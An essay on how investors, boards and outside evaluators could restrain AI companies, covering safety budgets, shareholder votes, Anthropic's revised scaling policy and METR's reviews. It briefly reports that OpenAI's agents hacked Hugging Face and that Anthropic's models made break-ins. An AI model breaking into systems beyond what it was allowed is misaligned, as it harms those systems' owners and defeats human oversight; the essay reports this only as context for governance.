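Safety spending is easier to compare with a budget than a delay is. Anthropic's figure of about 6% covers only research and leaves out the computing that serves customers. It comes from a sample week in July, before the company disclosed its models' break-ins and before most of the staff transfers. The figure also depends on what counts as safety work, because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. OpenAI moved resources to safety in August, but that shift can't be compared with Anthropic's 6% without a percentage measured the same way.

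The accounts give a rough upper limit on the cost. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion in 2025 on the computing used to train and run its models, and 6% of that is $440 million. For the year from October 2026, 6% of the $70.7 billion in commitments due is $4.2 billion. Research uses only part of the computing, so safety work at this share would cost less than either figure.

Doubling the share to 12% would therefore cost at most another $4.2 billion a year in computing, or about 0.2% of Anthropic's $1.75 trillion value after its first day of trading. The cost could be higher if the displaced research was worth more than the computing it used. Still, shareholders who tolerated a loss of only 1% would probably allow it, and Anthropic's shareholders can't outvote the founders anyway. The 6% share is therefore better evidence of how the company's leaders want to use their computers than of how much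 safety spending investors would allow.

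## When managers want to move faster than their investors

The case for slack depends on executives at AI companies wanting more restraint than their investors do, but some executives probably want less. An executive can use her freedom to launch a model before it is ready or to build a data center too big to pay for itself. In such cases, closer control by investors would make the public safer. Investors may also want caution for their own sake, because most of them own shares in many other companies that an AI catastrophe would damage.

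### Why an executive might race

Suppose the chief executive of the hypothetical $1 trillion company spends $60 billion on a data center that adds only $45 billion to the company's value. Shareholders lose $15 billion, the same as their net loss from the ten-week delay, but the data center brings the next dangerous model closer. Investors who tolerated losses of no more than $10 billion would have stopped both the delay and the data center.

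A manager may want to move faster than her investors because she likes running a large company, as Jensen thought oil executives did. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that managers with more freedom preferred a quiet life to building empires. But they studied established companies with factories, and people who found AI laboratories probably don't want a quiet life.

A manager may also want to release a model before her rivals do. Suppose a three-week repair to a new model would cost the company $6 billion in delay but save it $10 billion in lawsuits and lost customers. Shareholders would want the repair because it leaves the company $4 billion better off. If the manager owns 1% of the company, skipping the repair costs her $40 million, but she gets most of the credit for beating her rivals.

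An overconfident executive doesn't think she is sacrificing anything. In *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2008), the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate identified chief executives who held on to their stock options long after it made sense to cash them in, which suggests that they overestimated their companies' prospects. These executives had 65% higher odds of buying another company than other executives did. Investors reacted more negatively to their deals. Their companies' share prices fell by an average of 0.9% when they announced a deal, compared with 0.12% for other executives.

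Stock pay does little to restrain this kind of executive. If she believes the data center is worth $70 billion, she expects her 1% stake to gain $100 million, and doubling the stake makes her keener to build. Overconfidence about a model's safety would have a similar effect. In 2023, Board Agenda reported Tallarita's argument that AI companies need directors with "cognitive distance", who see the risks differently from the developers. He thought the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman may have had too little of it because so many of its members were AI experts.

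Even an executive who is frightened of AI may hurry if she thinks a careful company has to be in the lead. Anthropic has long justified its work this way. Suppose four companies each have a 25% chance of building the most powerful system first, and racing would raise her company's chance to 45%. She believes a catastrophe is 1 percentage point less likely if her company wins. Its better odds of winning then lower the risk by 0.2 points, so racing looks worthwhile even if her haste adds 0.1 points. But if all four executives reason this way, each company is back at 25% and their haste has added 0.4 points to the risk.

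### Meta's spending on AI

Mark Zuckerberg has pressed ahead with AI spending at Meta despite investors' doubts. In a September 2025 podcast interview, he said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he considered being too slow the greater risk. That sum was about a tenth of Meta's value at the time, far more than the 3% loss owners tolerate in the hypothetical example.

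In October 2025 Meta raised its planned capital spending for the year to at least $70 billion and told investors to expect a bigger increase in 2026. Its shares fell about 11% the next day. A hired chief executive might have cut the plan to keep her job, but Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, and in January Meta said it would spend $115 billion to $135 billion in 2026. This time the shares rose, so investors' doubts may have been mistaken or short-lived. Those doubts were also about money, not safety. But if investors had had enough votes to act on them in October, Meta would probably have built fewer data centers.

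People can value control of a company highly, apart from the money it brings them. In *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), the law professor Jeffrey Gordon gives the example of the Carroll family, who controlled Katy Industries and proposed buying out the other shareholders at $25.75 a share. When another group offered $27.80 for every share, the family withdrew its proposal and refused to sell. Gordon infers that the family valued the private benefits of control at more than the price on offer. A founder who hopes to build the first superhuman AI may value control even more.

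### What a catastrophe would cost the whole market

The shareholders of the $1 trillion company opposed the ten-week delay because it cost them $20 billion and saved them only $5 billion. That calculation covers only one company. If all the world's listed companies are worth $120 trillion and the catastrophe would halve their value, cutting its probability by 0.5 percentage points is worth $300 billion to investors who own shares across the whole market. A pension fund with 0.1% of every company gains $300 million from the delay and loses $20 million. It may lose less, because it also owns shares in the rivals that pick up the delayed company's customers.

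The diversified owner would want the delay even if it cut the risk by as little as 0.034 points, whereas an investor who held only the AI company's shares would need a cut of 2 points. In the same example, the public would break even at 0.02 points, so the diversified owner is much closer to the public than to the AI company's other shareholders.

Two of these assumptions matter a lot. If the new model would raise the value of other companies, delaying it postpones that gain. If investors require a return of 10% a year, the delay stops being worthwhile once the expected gain exceeds about 12% of the market's value.

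The other assumption is that the catastrophe would cut share prices by half. The delay pays for itself only if they would fall by more than 3.3%, and a disaster could kill a great many people without keeping prices that low for long. American share prices fell by about a third in early 2020 but had recovered by August, while Covid-19 was still killing people.

Gordon (2022), in *Systematic Stewardship*, turned this interest into advice for asset managers that run index funds, which hold every company in a market index. An investor with thousands of holdings can ignore one company's failure, because gains elsewhere make up for it, but can't diversify away a risk that threatens every holding. Gordon therefore thinks asset managers should use their influence to reduce such risks, and he names climate change, financial instability and social instability. An AI catastrophe would be another risk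 of this kind.

The same logic makes diversified investors less cautious about a single company. Gordon notes in the 2024 essay that they encourage companies to risk bankruptcy as long as the expected return is high enough. So they might support an AI company that risked bankruptcy to build one enormous data center, but they should object if its model endangered everyone else.

In *Externalities and the Common Owner*, Madison Condon (2019) similarly argued that shareholders with broad portfolios may direct a company away from maximizing its own profit because companies in a portfolio harm one another. In a shorter version, Condon (2021) used this argument to explain why institutional investors had put coordinated pressure on fossil fuel producers to cut their emissions.

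Critics of common ownership worry that funds with shares in every competitor would prefer less competition. Gordon answers that reducing market-wide risk also protects workers and consumers. But if investors jointly pressed every AI laboratory to delay its next model, they would reduce a risk and limit competition at the same time, and outsiders would struggle to tell which they wanted more.

### Why investors rarely act for the whole portfolio

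In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder tried to turn the portfolio argument into a legal duty. He argued that because most of Meta's shareholders were diversified, its directors had to consider the harm Meta did to those shareholders' other investments. The Delaware court dismissed the claim and held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as owners of that one company. The judge added that shareholders could write a broader duty into the company's charter, but Meta's shareholders would need Zuckerberg's votes to do that.

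Gordon agrees that directors have no such duty, but he thinks the business judgment rule lets them consider diversified owners' wishes. Kahan and Rock (2023) are more doubtful, warning that investors who tried to protect their whole portfolios would clash with corporate law's focus on the single company and could face serious legal risk. Gordon (2023) replied that companies already accommodate the wishes of controlling families, and that nobody who buys shares in a large public company today could be surprised if it did the same for diversified owners.

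Roberto Tallarita doubts that index funds would do much even if the law let them. *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (Tallarita, 2023) studied climate change and found three obstacles, which apply to AI to different degrees.

The first obstacle is that many companies have an owner who can ignore the funds. Tallarita examined 253 listed coal, oil and gas companies and estimated that insiders held more than 5% of the shares in two-thirds of them. This obstacle is at least as serious among the large AI developers. Founders can outvote the funds at Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic, and OpenAI has no listed shares for an index fund to buy. The funds would have more influence at Microsoft and Amazon, where no founder has a majority of the votes.

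Tallarita's second obstacle is that funds bear only part of the damage. The 30 largest exchange-traded funds run by BlackRock, the biggest asset manager, got 8% of their portfolio revenues from India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America, where 52% of the world's people live. Investors also discount the future heavily. At 7% a year, which is typical of the stock market, a dollar of damage in 50 years counts for 3 cents today, compared with 37 cents at the 2% that many climate experts would use. Discounting matters less for AI if the danger is close, because a dollar of damage in five years counts for 71 cents at 7% and 91 cents at 2%.

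The third obstacle is that one asset manager runs dozens of funds whose investors have different interests. In the example, a fund with more than about 14% of its money in the AI company would lose from the delay, while a fund that tracked the whole market would gain. The manager owes duties to the investors in both. *Fiduciary Deadlock* (Tallarita, 2023) describes a hypothetical emissions cut at ExxonMobil in which these duties conflict with one another and with the duties that the company's own managers owe its shareholders.

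Asset managers also earn little from any improvement they bring about. Suppose a manager holds 8% of every listed company and charges its investors 0.05% a year. The ten-week delay would make those investors about $22 billion better off after subtracting their share of its cost. The manager would earn about $11 million a year in extra fees and would have to use them to pay for the technical experts, the campaign and any lawsuits.

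Goshen and Hamdani (2025) conclude in *Will Systematic Stewardship Save the Planet?* that such investors are badly placed to direct companies towards efficient climate solutions, but could check that companies' lobbying matches their environmental promises. An index fund could make the same kind of check at an AI company without knowing how long a safety test should take. For example, it could ask why a company that publicly favors regulation lobbied against a particular bill.

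### Shareholders' welfare and the share price

Shareholders may also want restraint for reasons unrelated to their portfolios. The 2017 paper in which Hart and Zingales described amoral drift is mainly about the difference between the value of a company's shares and the welfare of its shareholders. The two diverge when shareholders care about other people and the company can prevent a harm more cheaply than shareholders could repair it themselves.

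In a 2019 lecture, Zingales illustrated this with the example of Ed Stack, the head of the retailer Dick's Sporting Goods, who said of his decision to restrict gun sales, "I don't really care what the financial implication is." A shareholder who agreed with Stack could not have undone the gun sales by donating her dividend.

A little concern for strangers changes the result in the AI example. The delay costs shareholders a net $15 billion and spares society $500 billion of expected damage. A shareholder who counts other people's losses at more than 3% of her own would vote for the delay, and the table uses a weight of 10%.

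| What shareholders want managers to maximize | Value of the delay to them ($bn) | Cost ($bn) | Would they order it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI company's share price | 5 | 20 | No |
| The value of everything they own | 300 | 20 | Yes |
| Their own welfare, with a 10% weight on strangers | 55 | 20 | Yes |

Suppose the chief executive is moderately cautious and plans to wait five weeks. If investors tie her pay more closely to the share price, she will shorten the delay. If they could vote on the delay and gave enough weight to strangers' losses, they would extend it to ten weeks. Both changes give shareholders more influence over her, but they have opposite effects on restraint.

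In *The New Corporate Governance*, Hart and Zingales (2022) argue that a concern for welfare explains why shareholders increasingly press companies to take actions that may lower their market value. But concern for other people doesn't always favor caution. A shareholder who expects a new model to cure diseases might vote to release it sooner. Also, the people who care are often savers with pensions, and employees of the funds that manage those pensions vote the shares.

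### How shareholders voted on AI

Most shareholders of the large technology companies have voted against proposals for more oversight of AI. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) reports that AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta won 7.6% of the vote on average in 2026, down from 9.8% in 2025 and 21.4% in 2024.

Founders' votes make the official results at Alphabet and Meta a misleading measure of what other shareholders want. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates other shareholders' support by assuming that all ten-vote shares were voted against the proposals. One proposal asked for a report on how Alphabet oversees the data it uses to train AI. It received 1.51 billion of the 12.37 billion votes cast, or 12.2%. Excluding the 8.36 billion votes attached to the ten-vote shares, estimated support was 37.6%. This is an upper limit, because support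 among other shareholders would be lower if any holders of ten-vote shares had voted in favor or not voted.

In *Meta AGM Results*, corpgov subtracted Zuckerberg's votes in the same way. The two 2025 estimates below extend these methods. The Alphabet estimate assumes that the founders' share of the vote was the same as in 2026. The Meta estimate uses the turnout reported by Meta (2025) and assumes that Zuckerberg had the same number of votes.

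| Company and year | What the proposal was about | Official support | Support without founders' votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2025 | Data used to train AI | 12.3% | About 38% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Data used to train AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Making the audit committee oversee AI | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Meta, 2025 | Data used to train AI | 9.9% | About 32% |
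| Meta, 2026 | Data used to train AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Meta, 2026 | Data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Amazon, 2025 | AI data centers and climate targets | 20.1% | No adjustment |
| Amazon, 2026 | AI data centers and climate targets | 18.4% | No adjustment |

None of these proposals would have passed even without the founders' votes, and none asked a company to delay a model. Most asked only for a report, and their supporters often appealed to profit as well. Microsoft's ballot in December 2025 included six shareholder proposals, several of them about AI, according to Boardroom Alpha, and none passed. PRI's *Report on AI Data Usage Oversight at Microsoft Corporation* records that supporters of one proposal argued that better data ethics might reduce regulatory risk and give Microsoft a competitive advantage. A shareholder could vote for that proposal without being willing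 to sacrifice any profit for other people's safety.

Some shareholders may have supported the aim but disliked the wording. Glass Lewis thinks investors hesitate to overrule a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible solution. Companies also keep some proposals off the ballot. Amazon sought to exclude seven in 2026, and none reached a vote.

But outside shareholders don't defer to management on everything. At Alphabet, an estimated 59% of them declined to support the executives' pay, and 96% wanted every share to have one vote, as did 85% at Meta. These investors clearly want more power over the founders. Their votes so far give little reason to think they would use it to slow AI down, although they could easily use it to cut spending on data centers.

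The 2026 votes at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta also came before July, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Microsoft's *Annual Meeting* page lists the company's 2026 meeting for December 8, which makes Microsoft the first of the four to meet with shareholders since the disclosure.

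## Replacing general freedom with specific powers to stop

Even investors who want more caution have reason to dislike managerial slack, because a manager can use it for a data center as easily as for a delay. They might prefer to tighten their overall control but set aside some money and authority that managers can use only for restraint.

Suppose the owners of the hypothetical $1 trillion company tolerate a loss of 1%, and its manager puts herself first. She takes all $10 billion of her slack as private benefits and doesn't delay the model. If the owners add a $15 billion reserve that she can spend only on delay, she waits the full ten weeks. The owners then give up $25 billion, which is $5 billion less than when they tolerated a 3% loss, and the public still gets the full $500 billion of protection.

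Owners who care only about returns would refuse to create the reserve, because without it they would lose only $10 billion, so someone else has to want it. A founder could create it before she sells any shares, but buyers would then pay less for them and she would bear the cost herself. Diversified investors might vote for the reserve, or legislators might require it.

Reserved money is also less flexible than slack. A fund for late releases doesn't help if the danger appears during training, as it did before some of the 2026 pauses. Managers may use the fund for repairs that owners would have demanded anyway. Investors can also challenge the fund more easily than general slack, because the fund is visible. But the public can't rely on slack that nobody can see, and the next chief executive may spend it differently.

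A power to stop can fail if its holder has little reason to use it, or if people who would lose money from a delay can take it away. After the OpenAI crisis, Tallarita argued that directors need more than independence from executives and investors. Board Agenda reports that he also wanted mechanisms that encourage directors to pursue the social goal, possibly including outside scrutiny of their decisions.

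### Who decides at Anthropic

Sharma proposes that boards specify who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it, what has to change before work restarts and who can override it. Before a release, the company would record who overrode the pause and why, so a chief executive could not go ahead first and explain later. Anyone who bypassed the rules would face consequences the board had set in advance.

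Anthropic has some specific powers to stop in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks first published in 2023. Under the current policy, the company issues a Risk Report every few months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report if the case for proceeding relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds little to the risk that other developers create anyway.

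According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an independent reviewer must examine the report if the model meets the very high bar for "highly capable" and Anthropic considers the report significantly redacted. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

Requiring the trust's approval makes sense when managers argue that a rival would do the same anyway, because commercial pressure makes that argument tempting. But managers largely control whether the trust votes. If they conclude that their own models pose little risk, they don't need the argument about rivals, and the two officials can approve the plans themselves.

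Outside experts have disputed such conclusions. In May, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August edition, METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic may have made both judgments in good faith, but a vote would have constrained the same people who made them.

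The policy is only partly protected against the two failures. Dario Amodei may be strongly committed to safety, but as a large shareholder he would bear part of the cost of any delay. The trustees own no shares, so they gain nothing from a release, but they also gain nothing from blocking one. Founders who disagreed with them could dissolve the trust if enough shareholders voted for it.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

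Until February 2026, the policy contained a firmer rule, which Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes as a binary trigger. If a model reached a certain level of capability, Anthropic would stop training unless it could be certain the model would be safe. But the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed temporary measures if the company could not put the required safeguards in place immediately.

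Version 3.0 removed the pledge. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that Anthropic said it would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. The company cited the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal regulation. It had hoped that similar policies would become an industry standard or shape the law, but this had happened only in part. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

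Gan's model partly supports this reasoning, because a company achieves much less when it slows down alone. But in the ten-week example, the public still gained when only one company waited, so competition doesn't by itself justify dropping the pledge.

Critics objected to both the broken promise and the new rule. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the newsletter thezvi credited Anthropic with announcing the change openly. But it argued that people had relied on the old commitments, and dropping them would make it harder for laboratories and governments to trust one another. Because Anthropic can change the new policy at any time, thezvi read it as a plan of action that depends on trust in the company.

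Anthropic had revised a commitment before. In 2023 it promised that by the time it reached the third of its safety levels, it would define the fourth, including tests that would give early warning. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that when Anthropic released its first model under third-level protections in May 2025, it had set capability thresholds for the fourth level but had not defined the detailed tests. A spokesperson said a 2024 revision had already replaced the 2023 policy.

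A company needs some way to correct rules that turn out to be badly designed. Discussing the August report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi accepts this but wants a much higher bar for loosening a rule while a decision is pending, because that is when managers are most likely to persuade themselves that a threshold shouldn't count.

The old pledge was therefore about as easy to revoke as general slack. Anthropic could have made it firmer by writing into the company's charter that any weakening requires the trust's consent. Requiring a shareholder vote instead would add little protection, because shareholders who would lose money from a pause would probably vote to drop the pledge.

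### Paying for 90 days

A body with the power to stop a release may hesitate if stopping would bankrupt the company. Sharma suggests asking the finance chief to model a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch. The model would show which computing bills would continue, what the company would still owe customers, and how the delay would affect its cash, its forecasts to investors and its employees' pay. He treats 90 days as a stress test, not a universal standard.

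In the earlier example, a company has $20 billion in cash, and holding back a new model costs it $1 billion a week. A 90-day delay would cost about $13 billion, so the company passes the test. If it then spends $10 billion of its cash on chips, it fails, even though it has no plans to delay a model. A board that insisted on passing the test would have to forgo the chips or raise more money first, so the rule would limit expansion well before any emergency.

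Contracts can make the reserve smaller. If the company could cancel half of its computing during a pause, it would lose only $0.3 billion a week, or about $4 billion over 90 days. The right to cancel would save $9 billion when used, so if the company expects a one-in-ten chance of needing such a pause in any year, the right would be worth up to $0.9 billion a year. A supplier might sell it for less if it could easily rent the machines to someone else.

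Anthropic has enough cash after its listing to pass the cash part of Sharma's test easily. But cash only raises the loss the company can survive. Lost sales and a smaller lead still hurt shareholders, and a cash reserve doesn't make them more willing to accept either.

Managers may want to build with unused cash, and activist investors may demand that the company pay it out. A reserve meant to fund a pause would be safer if nobody could spend it on anything else without the consent of the body that can order a pause. Even then, the reserve would help only if that body was willing to order one.

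### Bonuses for safety

Paying executives for safety might give them a reason to order a pause. But employees neglect whatever their employer can't measure, as in the example of the bonus for an early launch. An executive with a bonus for passing safety tests might choose easier tests, and one with a bonus for having few incidents might not look as hard for them.

Bebchuk and Tallarita criticized pay of this kind in *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (2022), a study of large American companies that linked chief executives' pay to environmental and social goals. The goals usually covered only a few aspects of a few groups' welfare, so executives could meet them while neglecting everything else. In almost all cases, outsiders could not tell whether the goals were demanding or simply a way to pay the executive more. An AI company's safety goals would be at least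 as hard to check if the company kept its test results secret.

Microsoft has tried something similar with security. In 2024, after hackers broke into its systems, it said it would base a third of the individual-performance part of senior executives' bonuses on cybersecurity. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, also asked for a smaller cash bonus that year and received about $5.2 million, roughly half what he would otherwise have received. His total pay was still about $79 million, most of it in stock.

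At Anthropic's first closing share price, a 1% change was worth about $233 million to each founder, so a $5 million safety bonus would hardly affect their decisions. Such a bonus could matter more to a lower-level manager who decides how long a testing team works. But in an ordinary company, directors elected by shareholders set the bonuses, and they can weaken a safety target that starts to cost too much.

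A simpler change would be for the company to pay release bonuses on the original date even if a safety committee ordered a delay. This would not require measuring safety. The people preparing the model would lose less from the committee's decision and have less reason to fight it. They would still own stock, so some of the pressure to release would remain.

### Evaluators inside the company

Directors and trustees can't sensibly use a power to stop if they know only what managers tell them. Anthropic announced in October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had begun giving METR access similar to its own employees'. It said that evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially or operationally.

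METR has worked with Anthropic on several different terms.

| METR's work | What it could examine | What Anthropic could do to the published findings |
|---|---|---|
| Review of misalignment risks, October 2026 | Only the company's internal Risk Report | Veto publication or redact any part |
| Review of how fast AI research is accelerating, November 2026 | Results from unreleased models, training and computing data, and about 15 staff interviews | Redact any non-public information |
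| Embedded evaluators, announced October 2026 | Internal systems, with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk teams | Require narrow redactions, but not veto findings on risks, incidents or practices |

Anthropic made no redactions to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), according to the review itself. But it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Evaluators with more access see more of what a company wants to keep secret, so deeper access doesn't necessarily give the public more evidence.

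For the November review, METR spent about 11 weeks on Anthropic's data and wrote a full report of roughly 100 pages. In an account quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR says its access included internal surveys, spending on AI agents and estimates of how efficiently the company trains its models. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases.

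METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment more than it should.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both reasons are plausible, but a company that wanted to hide an embarrassing finding could give the same ones, and outsiders could not tell the difference.

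The review still revealed something the public could not have learned from Anthropic's own report. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

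Two weeks after METR published its review, Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. METR's findings may have prompted this, but Anthropic was already preparing its own report on where it stood under the policy.

The embedded evaluators work under a separate arrangement with better terms for publication. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space and company hardware. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Evaluators with less access have weaker rights, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three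 tiers need the company's approval to publish.

METR has good reasons to report a danger, since it relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic and OpenAI could replace METR more easily than bribe it, because they choose their own evaluators. The trust's power to approve reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports provides some protection against this, as long as the trust exists.

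Evaluators also can't stop a release themselves. Anthropic could connect their findings to its existing rules by requiring the board and the trust to vote whenever an approved evaluator thought a model might have crossed a threshold. Managers could then no longer avoid the vote by judging the risk to be low. They could still argue that the evaluator was wrong, but they would have to persuade people who own no shares.
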